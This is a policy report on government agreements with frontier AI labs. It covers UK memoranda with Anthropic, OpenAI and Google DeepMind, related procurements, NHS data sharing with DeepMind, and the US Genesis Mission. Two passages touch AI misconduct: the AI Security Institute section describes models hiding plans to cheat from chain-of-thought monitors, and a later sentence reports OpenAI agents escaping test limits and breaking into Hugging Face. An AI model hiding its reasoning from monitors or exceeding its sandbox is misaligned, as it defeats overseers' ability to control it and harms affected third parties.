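Unlike the memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, the one with Google DeepMind also rules out processing personal data "between the parties" without an appropriate data-sharing agreement. This adds a little to British data protection law, which applies to all three companies whatever they sign. The law doesn't always require a data-sharing agreement between two organisations, although the regulator recommends one. But the requirement covers only processing between the parties, which are DSIT, acting for the Crown, and Google LLC in California. Hospital trusts and universities are separate legal bodies, and they hold much of the personal data that a lab would want for research. If a hospital gave patient files to Google DeepMind, as the Royal Free in London did in 2015, the transfer would fall outside this requirement, though data protection law would still apply.

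### Neither advantage nor disadvantage

The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI each end by stating that the document "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions". DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025), signed with a Canadian AI company, uses the same wording without the stray "against". The clause means that signing does not decide later purchases, but it does not address whether months of friendly meetings might help a company win contracts.

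Google DeepMind's version goes further, stating that taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company or its affiliates in any current or future competition. The mention of affiliates matters because Google Cloud, rather than Google DeepMind, would probably sell Gemini to departments. The clause protects rivals from a head start, but it also protects Google, because under the Procurement Act 2023 a public body planning a larger contract must exclude a supplier if early talks have given it an unfair advantage that nothing else can remove. A company that works closely with officials therefore runs some risk of being excluded from contracts it hopes to win.

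In the next sentence, the two sides address the same risk by stating that they do not intend to do anything "that could give rise to an organisational conflict of interest" in a future procurement. Such a conflict arises when a company's other work for a public body gives it influence over, or inside knowledge of, a competition it wants to enter. For example, a Google DeepMind engineer might spend six months with the Incubator for AI, the government's in-house development team, working out how software should handle planning applications. If a department then put that software out to tender, the engineer would have helped shape the requirements that Google and its competitors had to meet.

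The memorandum suggests this kind of loan in its section on public services but has no procedure for spotting conflicts of interest. Nobody has to keep a register of what the engineers worked on, or give competitors the same information before a tender.

The government was much more careful in 2026, when Matt Clifford, who chaired ARIA, a state agency that funds ambitious research, took a job at Anthropic. The science minister set out rules for his last weeks as chair in a letter to a parliamentary committee (McDonald, 2026). Clifford had to withdraw from decisions that could disproportionately benefit Anthropic, and ARIA could not agree any partnership with the company. ARIA also had to report to the ministry every fortnight on how it was applying these safeguards. The government could have applied similar rules to an engineer on loan.

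### The GOV.UK assistant

DSIT held a competition for the assistant that Anthropic is building for GOV.UK. It began on 25 March 2025, six weeks after Anthropic signed its memorandum, with a notice inviting companies to an online briefing. DSIT's *National AI Tender for frontier AI companies* (2025) divided the project into scan, pilot and scale stages. The scan was already over and had consisted of "two-way partnerships with AI vendors". DSIT didn't name the vendors, but of the three labs only Anthropic then had a memorandum, which was about AI for online government services. The notice was for companies with their own large language models. DSIT told consultancies and firms that install other companies' software that the pilot wasn't for them unless they joined another bidder.

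The tender followed on 18 August and gave companies 25 days to bid. DSIT's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025) describes an open competition with an estimated contract value of £0. *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion Procurement* (2025), from the trade association techUK, explains that the winner would work free for twelve months, with a "clear pathway to production deployment", while other companies could compete for paid supporting work. One of these supporting contracts may be a £99,000 award for cloud engineering on an initiative called GOV.UK Agents, listed in the government's register of awards, Contracts Finder (2026).

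Tarre (2026) reported in January, in *Anthropic to build Claude-powered AI assistant for GOV.UK*, that Anthropic had won the procurement. Anthropic links the result to the memorandum and calls the assistant one of the first major outcomes of the work that followed. The official record shows no such link. In March 2026, DSIT's page for the procurement listed the briefing notice and the tender but no award notice, so the public could not learn from it how many companies had bid or why Anthropic won.

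None of this shows that the department broke its promise about procurement. Any company could bid, and Anthropic was not the only one with inside knowledge. OpenAI had its own memorandum by August, and its models had been the first civil servants tried in GOV.UK Chat, a separate chatbot the Government Digital Service was building itself. By October 2025 the service was evaluating Anthropic's Claude models there instead. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, said it chose models on performance, security, data protection, cost and fit with government standards (Parallel Parliament, *Electronic Government*, 2025). Still, Anthropic had spent half a year discussing this subject with the department that would judge the bids, which must have helped it write a good one.

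The £0 price probably narrowed the field more than the memorandum did. Only a rich company can work free for a year, and it will do so because it expects something afterwards. The low value also put the tender below the threshold for the full procurement rules. By the end of the pilot, Anthropic will know the system and the officials better than any competitor. However, Anthropic says its engineers are working beside civil servants so that the government can maintain the assistant without them. The March 2025 notice planned the national rollout for 2026/27. A new competition for that stage, with real prices, would test neutrality better than the free pilot did.

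The assistant will also remember earlier conversations with each jobseeker. Anthropic says that users will control what it remembers and can opt out at any time. The memorandum's only safeguard is a general statement that the government will prioritise "privacy preservation", so the specific rules have to come from the law and the pilot's terms.

### ChatGPT at the justice ministry

On 22 October 2025 OpenAI announced that 2,500 Ministry of Justice staff would get ChatGPT Enterprise, its version for large organisations. This followed a pilot that, according to OpenAI, had saved time on drafting, legal work and document analysis. OpenAI's *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI* (2025) opens with the July memorandum and presents the new agreement as "building on this momentum".

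The purchase went through ordinary channels, and the records don't mention the memorandum. The Ministry of Justice's *MoJ Foundational AI Tool Licence procurement* (2025) shows an award of up to £6,753,400 to CDW, a software reseller, on 25 September for two years of licences. The notice doesn't mention OpenAI, but the file name for the same award in contract tracker Tussell's *MoJ Foundational AI Tool Licence procurement* (2025) refers to ChatGPT licences. If the whole sum went on 2,500 users, the cost would be about £1,350 per user per year. That looks high, so the figure may be a ceiling or may cover other things.

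It is harder to tell whether the ministry held a competition. It bought under a framework agreement, a list of suppliers that have already qualified to sell to the public sector. A buyer can run a small competition among them or, in some cases, buy directly from one. The notice covers both methods and does not specify which the ministry used, but it gives a closing date, which suggests that several suppliers could bid. If the ministry had already decided on ChatGPT, though, they would have competed only on the price of reselling it. Such a competition could save money, but it would not compare ChatGPT with Claude or Gemini.

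Tech Policy Press' *Despite Risks, the UK's Justice System Will Be Powered by ChatGPT* accused OpenAI of having promoted AI in public services and then "effectively put itself to the top of the procurement queue". The timing fits this reading, since the memorandum named justice as a possible area in July and the award came nine weeks later. The timing is also consistent with the ministry liking its pilot and buying the product. ITPro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI* noted in July that OpenAI's GPT-4o model already ran Consult, a government tool that sorts the public's responses to policy proposals. The memorandum may have made the sale easier, but OpenAI would have been a strong candidate without it.

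The same announcement gave British customers the option of storing their data in the United Kingdom, with the justice ministry to be the first to use it. OpenAI linked this to the memorandum's aim of sovereign capability. The option helps organisations that must keep their files in the country, but any business customer in Britain can choose it, so it was hardly a concession to the state. Storing data in Britain also doesn't remove it from the reach of American law, which can require American companies such as OpenAI to hand over data they hold abroad.

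An MP asked whether the government would routinely audit the security of these British storage sites. On 31 October, Narayan in effect answered not yet, and pointed to a planned cybersecurity law that would cover OpenAI's operations in shared data centres (Parallel Parliament, *OpenAI*, 2025).

### What the AI Security Institute gets

Google DeepMind's safety clause is the firmest of the three. Anthropic would continue its research with the AI Security Institute, OpenAI might expand its partnership, and Google DeepMind is to provide "priority technical access to its frontier models". The memorandum doesn't define that phrase. It could mean that the institute gets a model some weeks before the public does, or that its staff can test a version without the usual safeguards. The memorandum also doesn't set how early access starts or require Google to delay a release if the institute finds something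 alarming.

The institute was already testing models from all three companies under voluntary agreements before Google DeepMind signed, so the clause improves an existing arrangement, which seems to work reasonably well. In March 2026 Narayan said OpenAI and Anthropic had each fixed dozens of weaknesses found with the institute's help before releasing their models. He gave no figure for Google DeepMind. On 3 December 2026, after Anthropic had paused the release of its next frontier model, the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament's *USA* (2026)).

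The AI Security Institute announced a separate research memorandum with Google DeepMind on the same day as DSIT's. It covers longer-term questions, and the institute described the exchange as two-way, with shared access to data and ideas. One subject is how to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If a model plans to cheat on a task, the plan may appear there, and a person or a second model can catch it. The method fails if models learn to keep such plans out of their written reasoning. Researchers need a great deal of raw reasoning to study this, and companies usually show the public only a summary, so shared access to data could give the institute material it can't get elsewhere.

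Another subject is how AI affects economic activity, and Kahn mentions a third, its social and emotional effects on users. Records of how people use Google's models would be the useful data for both. The institute has not announced which data either side will share, or whether outside researchers will be able to check the joint papers against that data.

Kahn also asked Google DeepMind whether the institute could stay objective about the models of a company that was now its research partner. William Isaac, the company's director of responsibility, did not answer directly. He said the research was "a separate kind of relationship" from the two sides' other dealings and concerned future questions, not current models. He added that no money changed hands and that the results would be public. These are decent safeguards against outright bias, but a team that depends on Google's data for next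 year's paper still has a reason to avoid a quarrel over this year's test results, even if nobody mentions it. Keeping the testers and the joint researchers in separate teams would help, but neither side has announced that it will do so. There is no evidence so far that the institute has gone easy on Google, and it would know much less about the labs' models if it kept its distance from them.

The voluntary approach came under more pressure in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had agreed a year earlier to work with Britain on understanding and reducing security risks, but its memorandum does not require it to report incidents. In September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology, wrote to Narayan to ask what reporting rules existed, whether voluntary commitments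 were still enough, and whether the government was considering new legal requirements (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

### The charge that the memoranda produce little

Onwurah had criticised the OpenAI memorandum when it came out, calling it "very thin on detail" and asking for guarantees about data, according to Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal*. OpenAI announced "a strategic partnership to accelerate the adoption of artificial intelligence", but the memorandum contains no target, budget or deadline.

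The government's own replies are the best evidence for the critics. In March 2026 a member of parliament asked whether DSIT had agreed "specific, measurable deliverables" with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Narayan named none in his reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He said that the memoranda "support industry cooperation" and that the companies were already delivering. His three examples were the GOV.UK assistant, OpenAI's work with the justice ministry, and the AI Security Institute's research. Only the institute's research involved Google DeepMind, though the company's memorandum was just three months old.

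A few days later, UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reported that DSIT, replying to a freedom-of-information request, said it had "not undertaken any trials under the memorandum of understanding for OpenAI" in more than seven months. *UK OpenAI deal yields no trials after seven months* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that the consultancy Valliance, which filed the request, also asked which problems the government had prioritised and how many projects had moved beyond experiments. Valliance sells advice on adopting AI and benefits when the government is seen as bad at it, but the quoted statement comes from DSIT.

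The minister and his department can both be right, despite seeming to contradict each other, because the request concerned trials by DSIT and it was the justice ministry that bought ChatGPT. But then it's unclear what the memorandum contributed. If the justice ministry bought ChatGPT after its own pilot and through its own framework agreement, the purchase would probably have happened without the memorandum that Narayan credited. If the memorandum did lead to the purchase, the government should explain how, because it had given an assurance that signing would not affect procurement. The same problem arises with Anthropic and the GOV.UK assistant. Each success the government credits to these memoranda makes it harder to believe that they gave the companies no advantage.

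Onwurah's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee made a broader complaint in June 2026. *Rewiring the state* found that the government spends £26 billion a year on digital technology without a detailed, measurable plan, and that it depends too much on particular suppliers. The report covers digital government as a whole, so it doesn't show that the memoranda failed, but it does suggest that the department often fails to set targets and that their absence here has little to do with these three companies. Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip* reported that the members wanted a "period of over-correction", with compulsory new competitions and open standards, to help British cloud companies.

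DSIT was asked how many of its AI memoranda were with companies based in Britain. It listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Cohere and Anthropic and said that all had "significant office presence or headquarters in the UK". The reply in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) gives no number. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to Google, and Google LLC is the party to its memorandum. The other four companies are American or Canadian. On fair access to contracts, Narayan pointed to a new commercial strategy meant to help small British firms.

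The government's best defence is that it never claimed these documents would do much alone. A statement of intent brings officials and engineers together, and contracts and research agreements follow if the meetings go well. Two public services now use or are testing the labs' models, and the institute has a research partnership with Google DeepMind. That is a fair result for documents that committed no public money, but it doesn't excuse the lack of public reports, which would have cost little to produce. An annual page for each memorandum, listing meetings, projects, data shared and contracts won, would let Parliament judge whether the work was worthwhile and whether anyone had gained an unfair advantage.

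It is now less clear who would write such a page. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged DSIT with the business department and moved digital policy to the culture department, leaving the future home of the Government Digital Service uncertain, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). Narayan became minister for AI, a post split between the Cabinet Office and the merged department. Google DeepMind's memorandum runs until December 2028, and those with Anthropic and OpenAI have no end date.

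## DeepMind and the British health service: what happened when patient records moved

Two London hospital trusts gave patient data to DeepMind about ten years before the company's memorandum with the British government. The Royal Free sent identifiable records for an app designed to warn doctors about kidney injury, and Moorfields Eye Hospital sent de-identified scans for research. Google already owned DeepMind at the time, and the company became Google DeepMind in 2023.

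The Royal Free no longer uses the app, and Parliament has replaced the data protection law that applied at the time. But this is still the best-documented case of a public body giving data to a frontier lab, because journalists, a regulator and two courts examined the documents.

### What the Royal Free signed

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that contributes to about 40,000 deaths a year in Britain. Doctors can prevent some of these deaths if they notice the condition in time. University College London had been working on an early-warning system, but the project ended in 2015, and doctors from the Royal Free asked DeepMind to build a new one. Powles and Hodson (2017) pointed out in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* that the company had no experience of providing health care. Julia Powles was a legal scholar at Cambridge, and Hal Hodson was the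 journalist who had broken the story in New Scientist.

On 29 September 2015 the hospital and Google UK signed an eight-page information-sharing agreement. It allowed DeepMind to build alerts for kidney injury, and also tools for "detection, diagnosis and decision support" covering many other illnesses, as part of a platform called Patient Rescue. The High Court judge who later heard the patients' claim quoted this statement of purpose in *Prismall v Google UK* (Williams, 2023).

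The agreement also had some sensible limits. The hospital remained the data controller, the body that decides why and how anyone uses the data, and DeepMind was the processor, working on the hospital's instructions. If DeepMind used records for anything other than patients' direct care, it had to replace the names with codes. By 29 September 2017, DeepMind had to return all identifiable data and destroy whatever was left.

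In October 2015 the Royal Free hospital began sending DeepMind a live data feed that had previously gone to University College London. (Powles and Hodson date the start to 18 November.) It also sent up to four years of older records. The records covered about 1.6 million people. Whenever a hospital admitted a patient, ordered a test or received a result, its computers generated a message, which could include the patient's name, address, date of birth and ethnic origin, and sometimes a doctor's notes. The transfer included blood tests that family doctors had sent to the Royal Free's laboratory, so it probably included data on people who had never been to the hospital.

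Nobody asked the patients, told them or gave them a chance to opt out.

The two sides did little checking beforehand. According to Powles and Hodson, neither consulted the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, or the health research and medical device regulators about the transfer. DeepMind filled in a standard self-assessment of its computer security. A privacy assessment began on 8 October, after the agreement was in place, and left out the historical records. In November an NHS ethics committee approved a DeepMind study that would have used machine learning to predict kidney injury, but the company says it never pursued the project.

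### Streams and the memorandum

The app, Streams, was a simple product for a company like DeepMind, and ran on dedicated iPhones for certain doctors at the hospital. When a patient's blood test came in, the app applied a standard NHS formula to the level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. If the level had risen too much since earlier tests, the app alerted the doctor and showed the patient's records. Cían Hughes, a doctor who helped develop Streams, told the court that the formula used no AI.

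DeepMind and the hospital signed a memorandum of understanding on 28 January 2016 that shows more clearly why an AI company wanted the job. The five-year memorandum was not legally binding and listed possible projects, including software to predict which patients would deteriorate or die, to manage beds, and to read the heartbeat traces of babies during labour. DeepMind wanted the Royal Free as an "Anchor Partner", a main site for developing future products. The hospital hoped for "reputational gain from a strategic alliance with an unrivalled partner". Powles and Hodson concluded that DeepMind most wanted data for machine learning research. Governments and labs have been trading something similar since 2025.

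The memorandum did not transfer any data, and each project was to have its own agreement. But DeepMind already had the records, and the September agreement allowed much of what the memorandum only discussed. Promising separate agreements for later projects does little to protect patients if the first agreement is broad enough to cover them all.

DeepMind announced Streams in February 2016 without mentioning how many records it held. New Scientist revealed the scale of the transfer on 29 April, and the memorandum came out in June through a freedom-of-information request. In November the hospital and DeepMind replaced the original agreement with a much more detailed contract.

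### Why "direct care" failed

The hospital's legal case depended on "direct care", which the General Medical Council defines as activities that "directly contribute to the diagnosis, care and treatment of an individual". A surgeon doesn't need a patient's permission to brief the overnight nurse, because any patient would expect it. Lawyers call this implied consent. Implied consent doesn't cover research or planning, for which a hospital normally needs explicit consent or special approval under section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006, a route the Royal Free did not use.

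The hospital and DeepMind argued that any patient might develop kidney injury, so the app needed everyone's records. This argument has some merit, because no one can know in advance who will fall ill, and the alert system needs earlier blood tests for comparison. But the Royal Free itself said that more than one in six inpatients had kidney injury, which leaves a large majority without it. The data also included people who had left the hospital years before and people who had died. Powles and Hodson added, persuasively, that the same argument would justify DeepMind holding the records of every NHS patient, since any of them might one day need Streams.

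On 3 July 2017 the ICO ruled that the hospital had broken the Data Protection Act 1998. It examined only the clinical safety testing of Streams before the launch. The ICO did not accept that this testing was direct care, because it did not treat the patients whose records were used. The hospital therefore had no implied consent, and without consent it was still bound by its duty of confidence. In Williams's summary, the ICO found breaches of four data protection principles, which cover lawfulness, excessive data, patients' rights, and security, including the contract with a processor. The ICO also said in *Royal Free* (2017) that the hospital had not adequately informed patients.

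The ICO asked the hospital to sign an undertaking to put things right but made no finding against DeepMind, which it treated as a processor. Powles and Hodson had argued that DeepMind was probably a joint controller, because it had so much say over how to store and structure the data. Their view seems closer to how the project worked, but the ICO's view left legal responsibility with the hospital, which knew much less about the technology than DeepMind did.

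DeepMind still disputes how much data the testing involved. According to Hughes, the company designed Streams and first tested it with invented patients. He said doctors later compared its alerts with their own diagnoses for only 200 to 300 real patients. The other records were in the app at the time, but he said nobody opened them through it during this testing. In *Prismall v Google*, the Court of Appeal did not resolve the dispute because it made no difference to the decision (Sharp, Davies and Dingemans, 2024).

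Linklaters, the law firm that the hospital hired to audit Streams, disagreed with the ICO about direct care. It concluded in May 2018 that testing could count as direct care and that the hospital had not breached its duty of confidence. Dame Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian, an independent adviser on health data, disagreed with Linklaters. The National Data Guardian (2018) told the ICO that there should be "no surprises" for patients about who has seen their confidential information. Caldicott (2016) had already told the hospital that apps like Streams could help patients, but warned that "harm may be done" if hospitals were not open about data.

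### DeepMind's reply

On the day of the ruling, Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder, and Dominic King, who led its health team, wrote in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* (2017) that the company had "underestimated the complexity of the NHS and of the rules around patient data". They admitted that the first agreement should have been more detailed and that DeepMind should have publicised the work when it began. But they also said that the hospital had stayed in control throughout and that nobody had raised concerns about the safety or security of the data.

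The company was less conciliatory about Powles and Hodson's paper. King's team sent the journal a letter that criticised the paper and defended DeepMind's work, and the editor, Luis Kun, printed it in full along with Powles and Hodson's reply.

DeepMind's best defence, which it made later in court, was that it had used Royal Free records only for Streams and had dropped the wider Patient Rescue project. The patients' lawyers could not show otherwise. But Powles and Hodson objected mainly to what the contract allowed, regardless of DeepMind's intentions, and Suleyman and King largely conceded that point.

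Streams went live in February 2017 and seems to have been useful. Suleyman and King reported that it was saving nurses up to two hours a day, and Hughes estimated that it had produced 52,000 alerts, but neither figure shows whether fewer patients died.

The Royal Free London says that DeepMind announced in November 2018 that Streams and its team would move to Google Health, and that the hospital signed new agreements with Google Health UK in September 2019. The move was hard to reconcile with DeepMind's promise that the data would "never be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services", because Streams was now a Google product. The ICO had already said in July 2019 that the hospital had done everything the undertaking required. The Royal Free stopped using the app for kidney alerts in about November 2019 and for everything else by 31 January 2023.

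### Prismall v Google

Andrew Prismall, a former Royal Free patient, tried to win compensation for all 1.6 million people. He brought a claim under data protection law in 2021, but dropped it after the Supreme Court rejected Lloyd v Google, a similar mass claim about iPhone users. In April 2022 he sued Google UK and DeepMind again, this time for misuse of private information.

English courts let one person sue on behalf of a group only if everyone in it has "the same interest". Both sides accepted that each of the 1.6 million people therefore needed a claim with a realistic chance of success, so the case depended on the weakest claim in the group.

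Sharp and colleagues gave the example of a patient who goes to Chase Farm, one of the trust's hospitals, with a suspected broken leg. The leg is only bruised, and the doctor gives the patient a painkiller. The patient then posts all of this on social media. Because the hospital's record contains nothing that the patient hasn't made public, the patient can't reasonably expect the courts to treat it as private. This patient's claim would fail, and the whole group's claim would fail as a result, including those of people with serious illnesses they had told nobody about.

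Williams threw the case out in May 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld her decision on 11 December 2024. To show that patients sometimes publicise their treatment, Google's lawyers had cited two newspaper interviews, one with a new mother and one in which Prismall discussed his liver transplant in support of organ donation. The appeal judges called this "not an attractive" argument from a company that had used patients' data "for its own commercial purposes" without their knowledge or consent.

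Neither court ruled that the transfer was lawful. Williams found that "some, but by no means all" of the use that Prismall complained about was direct care, and the appeal judges saw no need to decide which uses qualified. Both sides accepted that individual patients might still sue and win within the time limit, which is usually six years. Most patients have probably missed it, and few people would go to court alone for modest damages. The appeal judges said that group claims of this kind would always be "very difficult to bring". Patients therefore have to rely mostly on regulators, and on the hospital getting the agreement right at the start.

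### What Moorfields gave and what it got

The Moorfields project also began in July 2015, when a doctor, the eye specialist Pearse Keane, asked DeepMind whether AI could detect two common causes of sight loss, age-related macular degeneration and diabetic retinopathy. DeepMind (2016) called it the company's first medical research project with an NHS trust. Because this was research, the hospital couldn't rely on direct care as grounds for sharing patient data. It removed patients' identities from the scans and obtained research approval before the work began, and the researchers published their plan in an open-access journal.

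The project was to use about a million optical coherence tomography scans, which are detailed cross-sections of the retina made with light. According to Moorfields Eye Hospital's *DeepMind Updates* (2019), the AI system used two types of neural network. The system marked ten features of eye disease on each scan, then recommended how urgently the patient needed to see a specialist, based on the most serious condition it had found. Doctors could look at the marked scan to see what the recommendation was based on.

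In August 2018 the researchers reported that the system made the right referral decision 94% of the time across more than 50 eye diseases, matching leading specialists who judged the same scans. Moorfields was then receiving more than 1,000 scan referrals a day, according to DeepMind (2018). At 94% accuracy the system would get about 60 of them wrong each day, though specialists would probably make about as many mistakes. The test used old scans, so the system still needed clinical trials and regulatory approval before doctors could use it on patients.

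| | Moorfields | DeepMind, later Google Health |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave | About a million de-identified scans, doctors' expertise | Engineers, computing, cleaning and labelling of scans |
| Kept | The cleaned and labelled database | The trained model |
| Gained | Use of the model for non-commercial research, free use of any approved product at 30 sites for five years | Training on the hospital's scans, the chance to sell a product elsewhere |

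The free product is the easiest part of the public's share to price. Suppose Google charged other hospitals an illustrative £10 a scan. At 1,000 scans a day, Moorfields would save £3.65 million a year, or about £18 million over five years. But the offer is worth nothing until there is an approved product, and none seems to have appeared. Even then, it would be free only at Moorfields and only for the initial period, while every other NHS hospital might have to pay from the start for a tool that NHS patients helped to make.

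The database has probably been worth more so far. DeepMind did a lot of work to clean and label the scans, work that Moorfields might have struggled to pay for, and the hospital owns the result as a "non-commercial public asset". By August 2018 nine other studies were using it. Companies still want the hospital's eye data, as Eye News' *insitro and UK's INSIGHT at Moorfields Eye Hospital announce collaboration* shows. insitro, a drug discovery company, plans to build a large AI model on the scans to look for signs of brain disease. It isn't clear how much DeepMind's labelling contributed to that collection.

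Before these terms were public, Powles and Hodson had suggested that the NHS ask for a stake in any products, or a binding promise of a discount or free use for the whole service. Moorfields got less than that, though its deal was still much better than the Royal Free's, with proper approvals and a lasting benefit for the hospital. But DeepMind got a model it could develop and sell anywhere, while the hospital's rights to it were limited to research and a few years of free use.

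### What a data-sharing agreement has to settle

A hospital or ministry that gives data to a lab should have answers to seven questions in writing before any data moves.

- Purpose. The agreement should name the product and the patients it is for, and require a new agreement for anything else. "Alerts for acute kidney injury at the Royal Free's hospitals" would have been enough for Streams. Public promises belong in the contract too. Powles and Hodson found little or no legal backing for DeepMind's promise to keep the records apart from Google's other data.
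- Legal basis. Treating patients, testing software and doing research may each need a different one. In its advice to hospitals after the case, the ICO told them to settle this at the start and take expert advice early.
- Minimum data. Powles and Hodson suggested that Streams should load a patient's history only after the patient had the relevant blood test. The hospital later told DeepMind to delete everything from before about November 2014, which suggests that the app could manage without it. The real records could also have waited until DeepMind had finished its tests with invented patients.
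- Rights in trained models. The parties have to decide who owns the model, who may sell it, what the public body pays and for how long. They should also decide what happens if the company reorganises. Moorfields started with DeepMind and ended up with Google Health, and in 2018 it said that the training data would move to Google's cloud in Britain and the United States.
- Audit. Someone independent of the company must be able to see who opened which records. Nine years after the Royal Free transfer, the two sides were still arguing in court over whether the testing had used 1.6 million people's data or 300 people's. Access logs open to the regulator could have settled this. DeepMind did appoint nine outside reviewers for its health work, but it chose them itself, and they had published nothing by the end of January 2017.
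- Deletion. The Royal Free agreement did this fairly well, with a fixed date and a duty to return or destroy identifiable data. A research agreement also has to cover backups, coded copies and the model itself.
- Publication. Patients can object only to what they know about. DeepMind announced its later NHS partnerships and published the contracts, which would have spared it much of the trouble at the Royal Free.

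### The rules in 2025 and 2026

British rules on health data are stricter than they were in 2015. The UK General Data Protection Regulation and the Data Protection Act 2018 have replaced the 1998 Act. A hospital must now assess privacy risks before it starts any high-risk use of data, so beginning the assessment after signing an agreement would be harder to defend. Processors have their own legal duties, and fines can reach £17.5 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duty of confidence and section 251 still apply.

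Since May 2018, patients in England have also been able to refuse the use of their confidential information for research and planning. *The Ethical Digital Surgeon*, an article for surgeons, called this opt-out a key step in the right direction after the Streams affair. But the opt-out doesn't cover properly anonymised data or direct care, which was the Royal Free's justification for sharing the records.

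The biggest practical change is that NHS England wants researchers to analyse records inside secure data environments, protected systems they log in to, without taking copies away. A company can still learn a lot from records this way, and may be able to take out a trained model if the rules allow it, but it doesn't end up with 1.6 million patient files on its own servers.

The government also wants more companies to use health data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes clear that scientific research can include commercial research. In April 2025 the government and Wellcome, a medical charity, announced up to £600 million for a Health Data Research Service, which would give researchers one place to access NHS data.

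Neither these laws nor the rule on personal data in Google DeepMind's 2025 memorandum sets a price for the data or specifies who owns a model trained on it. A hospital that wanted to repeat the Moorfields project would still have to negotiate the price and ownership terms with Google.

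## The US Department of Energy and the labs: access to national laboratory data

At Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, the US Department of Energy has put OpenAI's models on the laboratory's own supercomputer, so scientists can use them without sending data to the company. The Royal Free, by contrast, sent its patient records to DeepMind.

Los Alamos is one of the department's 17 national laboratories, which study subjects from particle physics to the power grid. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to join the laboratories' computers, the government's scientific data and AI models in a single platform. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) gives the mission's goal as doubling scientific productivity within a decade. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, leads the mission.

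### What the executive order requires

Trump set up the Genesis Mission by executive order, which a later president can withdraw. Gil wants Congress to put the mission into law, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). Under the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the energy secretary had 120 days to identify the first datasets and models and plan how to bring in more, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on at least one national problem. The order sets no deadline for the rules for outside partners.

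| Subject | What the secretary must produce | What the order leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data handling | Uniform, "stringent" rules for partners using federal datasets, models and computers, in line with laws on secrecy, privacy and exports | Which datasets a company may use, and whether it may train on them |
| Inventions | Clear policies on ownership, licensing and sale, including for discoveries from experiments that AI directs | Who owns them |
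| Trade secrets | A policy to protect them | What counts as a secret, and for how long |
| Cybersecurity | Common standards for outside partners | The standards themselves |
| Vetting | Procedures for checking and authorising users | Who does the checking |

Ownership of inventions may cause the most trouble. Suppose an AI agent plans 400 experiments, a robot carries them out, and one produces a better battery material. The laboratory owns the robot, a company made the agent, and a scientist set the goal. US patents need a human inventor, so the scientist would have to show a real contribution to the idea, and the company might still want a share of the income. The parties can agree on ownership and income much more easily before anyone knows what the material is worth.

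The order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court, so a university or company that thinks the rules are unfair can't sue under it.

### Twenty-four memoranda

Twenty-four organisations had signed memoranda with the department by 18 December 2025. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, along with chipmakers and cloud companies. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), each had either answered a public request for information or was already working with the department and its laboratories. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, called the agreements "24 new research partnerships", though the same announcement describes the signatories more modestly as organisations "interested in collaborating".

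The companies' own accounts fit the modest version better. OpenAI describes its memorandum as a framework for sharing information and coordinating work, possibly on fusion energy, and leaves each project to a "follow-on" agreement. Anthropic announced a "multi-year partnership" on energy, biology and scientific productivity, but says only that it "seeks to provide" the department's researchers with its Claude models and a team of engineers, and refers to "potential future arrangements".

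Anthropic also says that Claude "has the capacity to access fifty years of DOE research", but doesn't specify whether this means research reports or the raw measurements behind them. The department already publishes many research reports that anyone can download, so this access may not involve a large transfer of data.

### From a memorandum to the data

A company that has signed a memorandum still has several steps to go before it can work with laboratory data.

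1. Statement of intent. The memorandum lets officials and company staff exchange information and look for projects. It is an agreement with the department, whereas contractors run most of the laboratories. A subsidiary of the engineering company Honeywell runs Sandia, for example.
2. Project proposal. Company and laboratory staff write down the problem, the data they need and who will do what. A rotating council of six people assesses new partnerships on technical grounds, according to a Department of Energy fact sheet, and gives each partner a single point of contact. A company can also join a team applying for a public grant.
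3. Contract. The company and the laboratory sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) for joint research, or a user-facility agreement if the company mainly wants time on a laboratory's equipment.
4. Security vetting. The department checks the company and its people for foreign ties.
5. Work on the data. The user logs in and gets whatever access the people in charge of each dataset allow.

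In a CRADA, both sides can contribute staff, equipment and know-how. The company can also contribute money, but the laboratory can't pay the company. Usually each side owns what its own people invent. The company gets an option on an exclusive licence to the laboratory's inventions in an agreed field, and the government keeps the right to use them for free. The two sides can keep commercially valuable results confidential for up to five years. Under a user-facility agreement, which is simpler, a company that intends to publish its results normally pays nothing for time on equipment such as an X-ray source, and one that wants to keep them private pays the full cost.

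These arrangements suit an invention such as a new alloy better than a trained model. If a company uses laboratory data to improve its general model, the improvement becomes part of a product it sells to everyone, and the laboratory's contribution is hard to separate out. The department saw this problem early. The Department of Energy's *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) asked whether its standard patent and data rights were a barrier to AI work and how it could use more flexible contracts instead of its model CRADA. It also invited companies to suggest replacement wording. Asking companies is a sensible way to learn what deters them, though those that answered had an obvious interest in looser terms.

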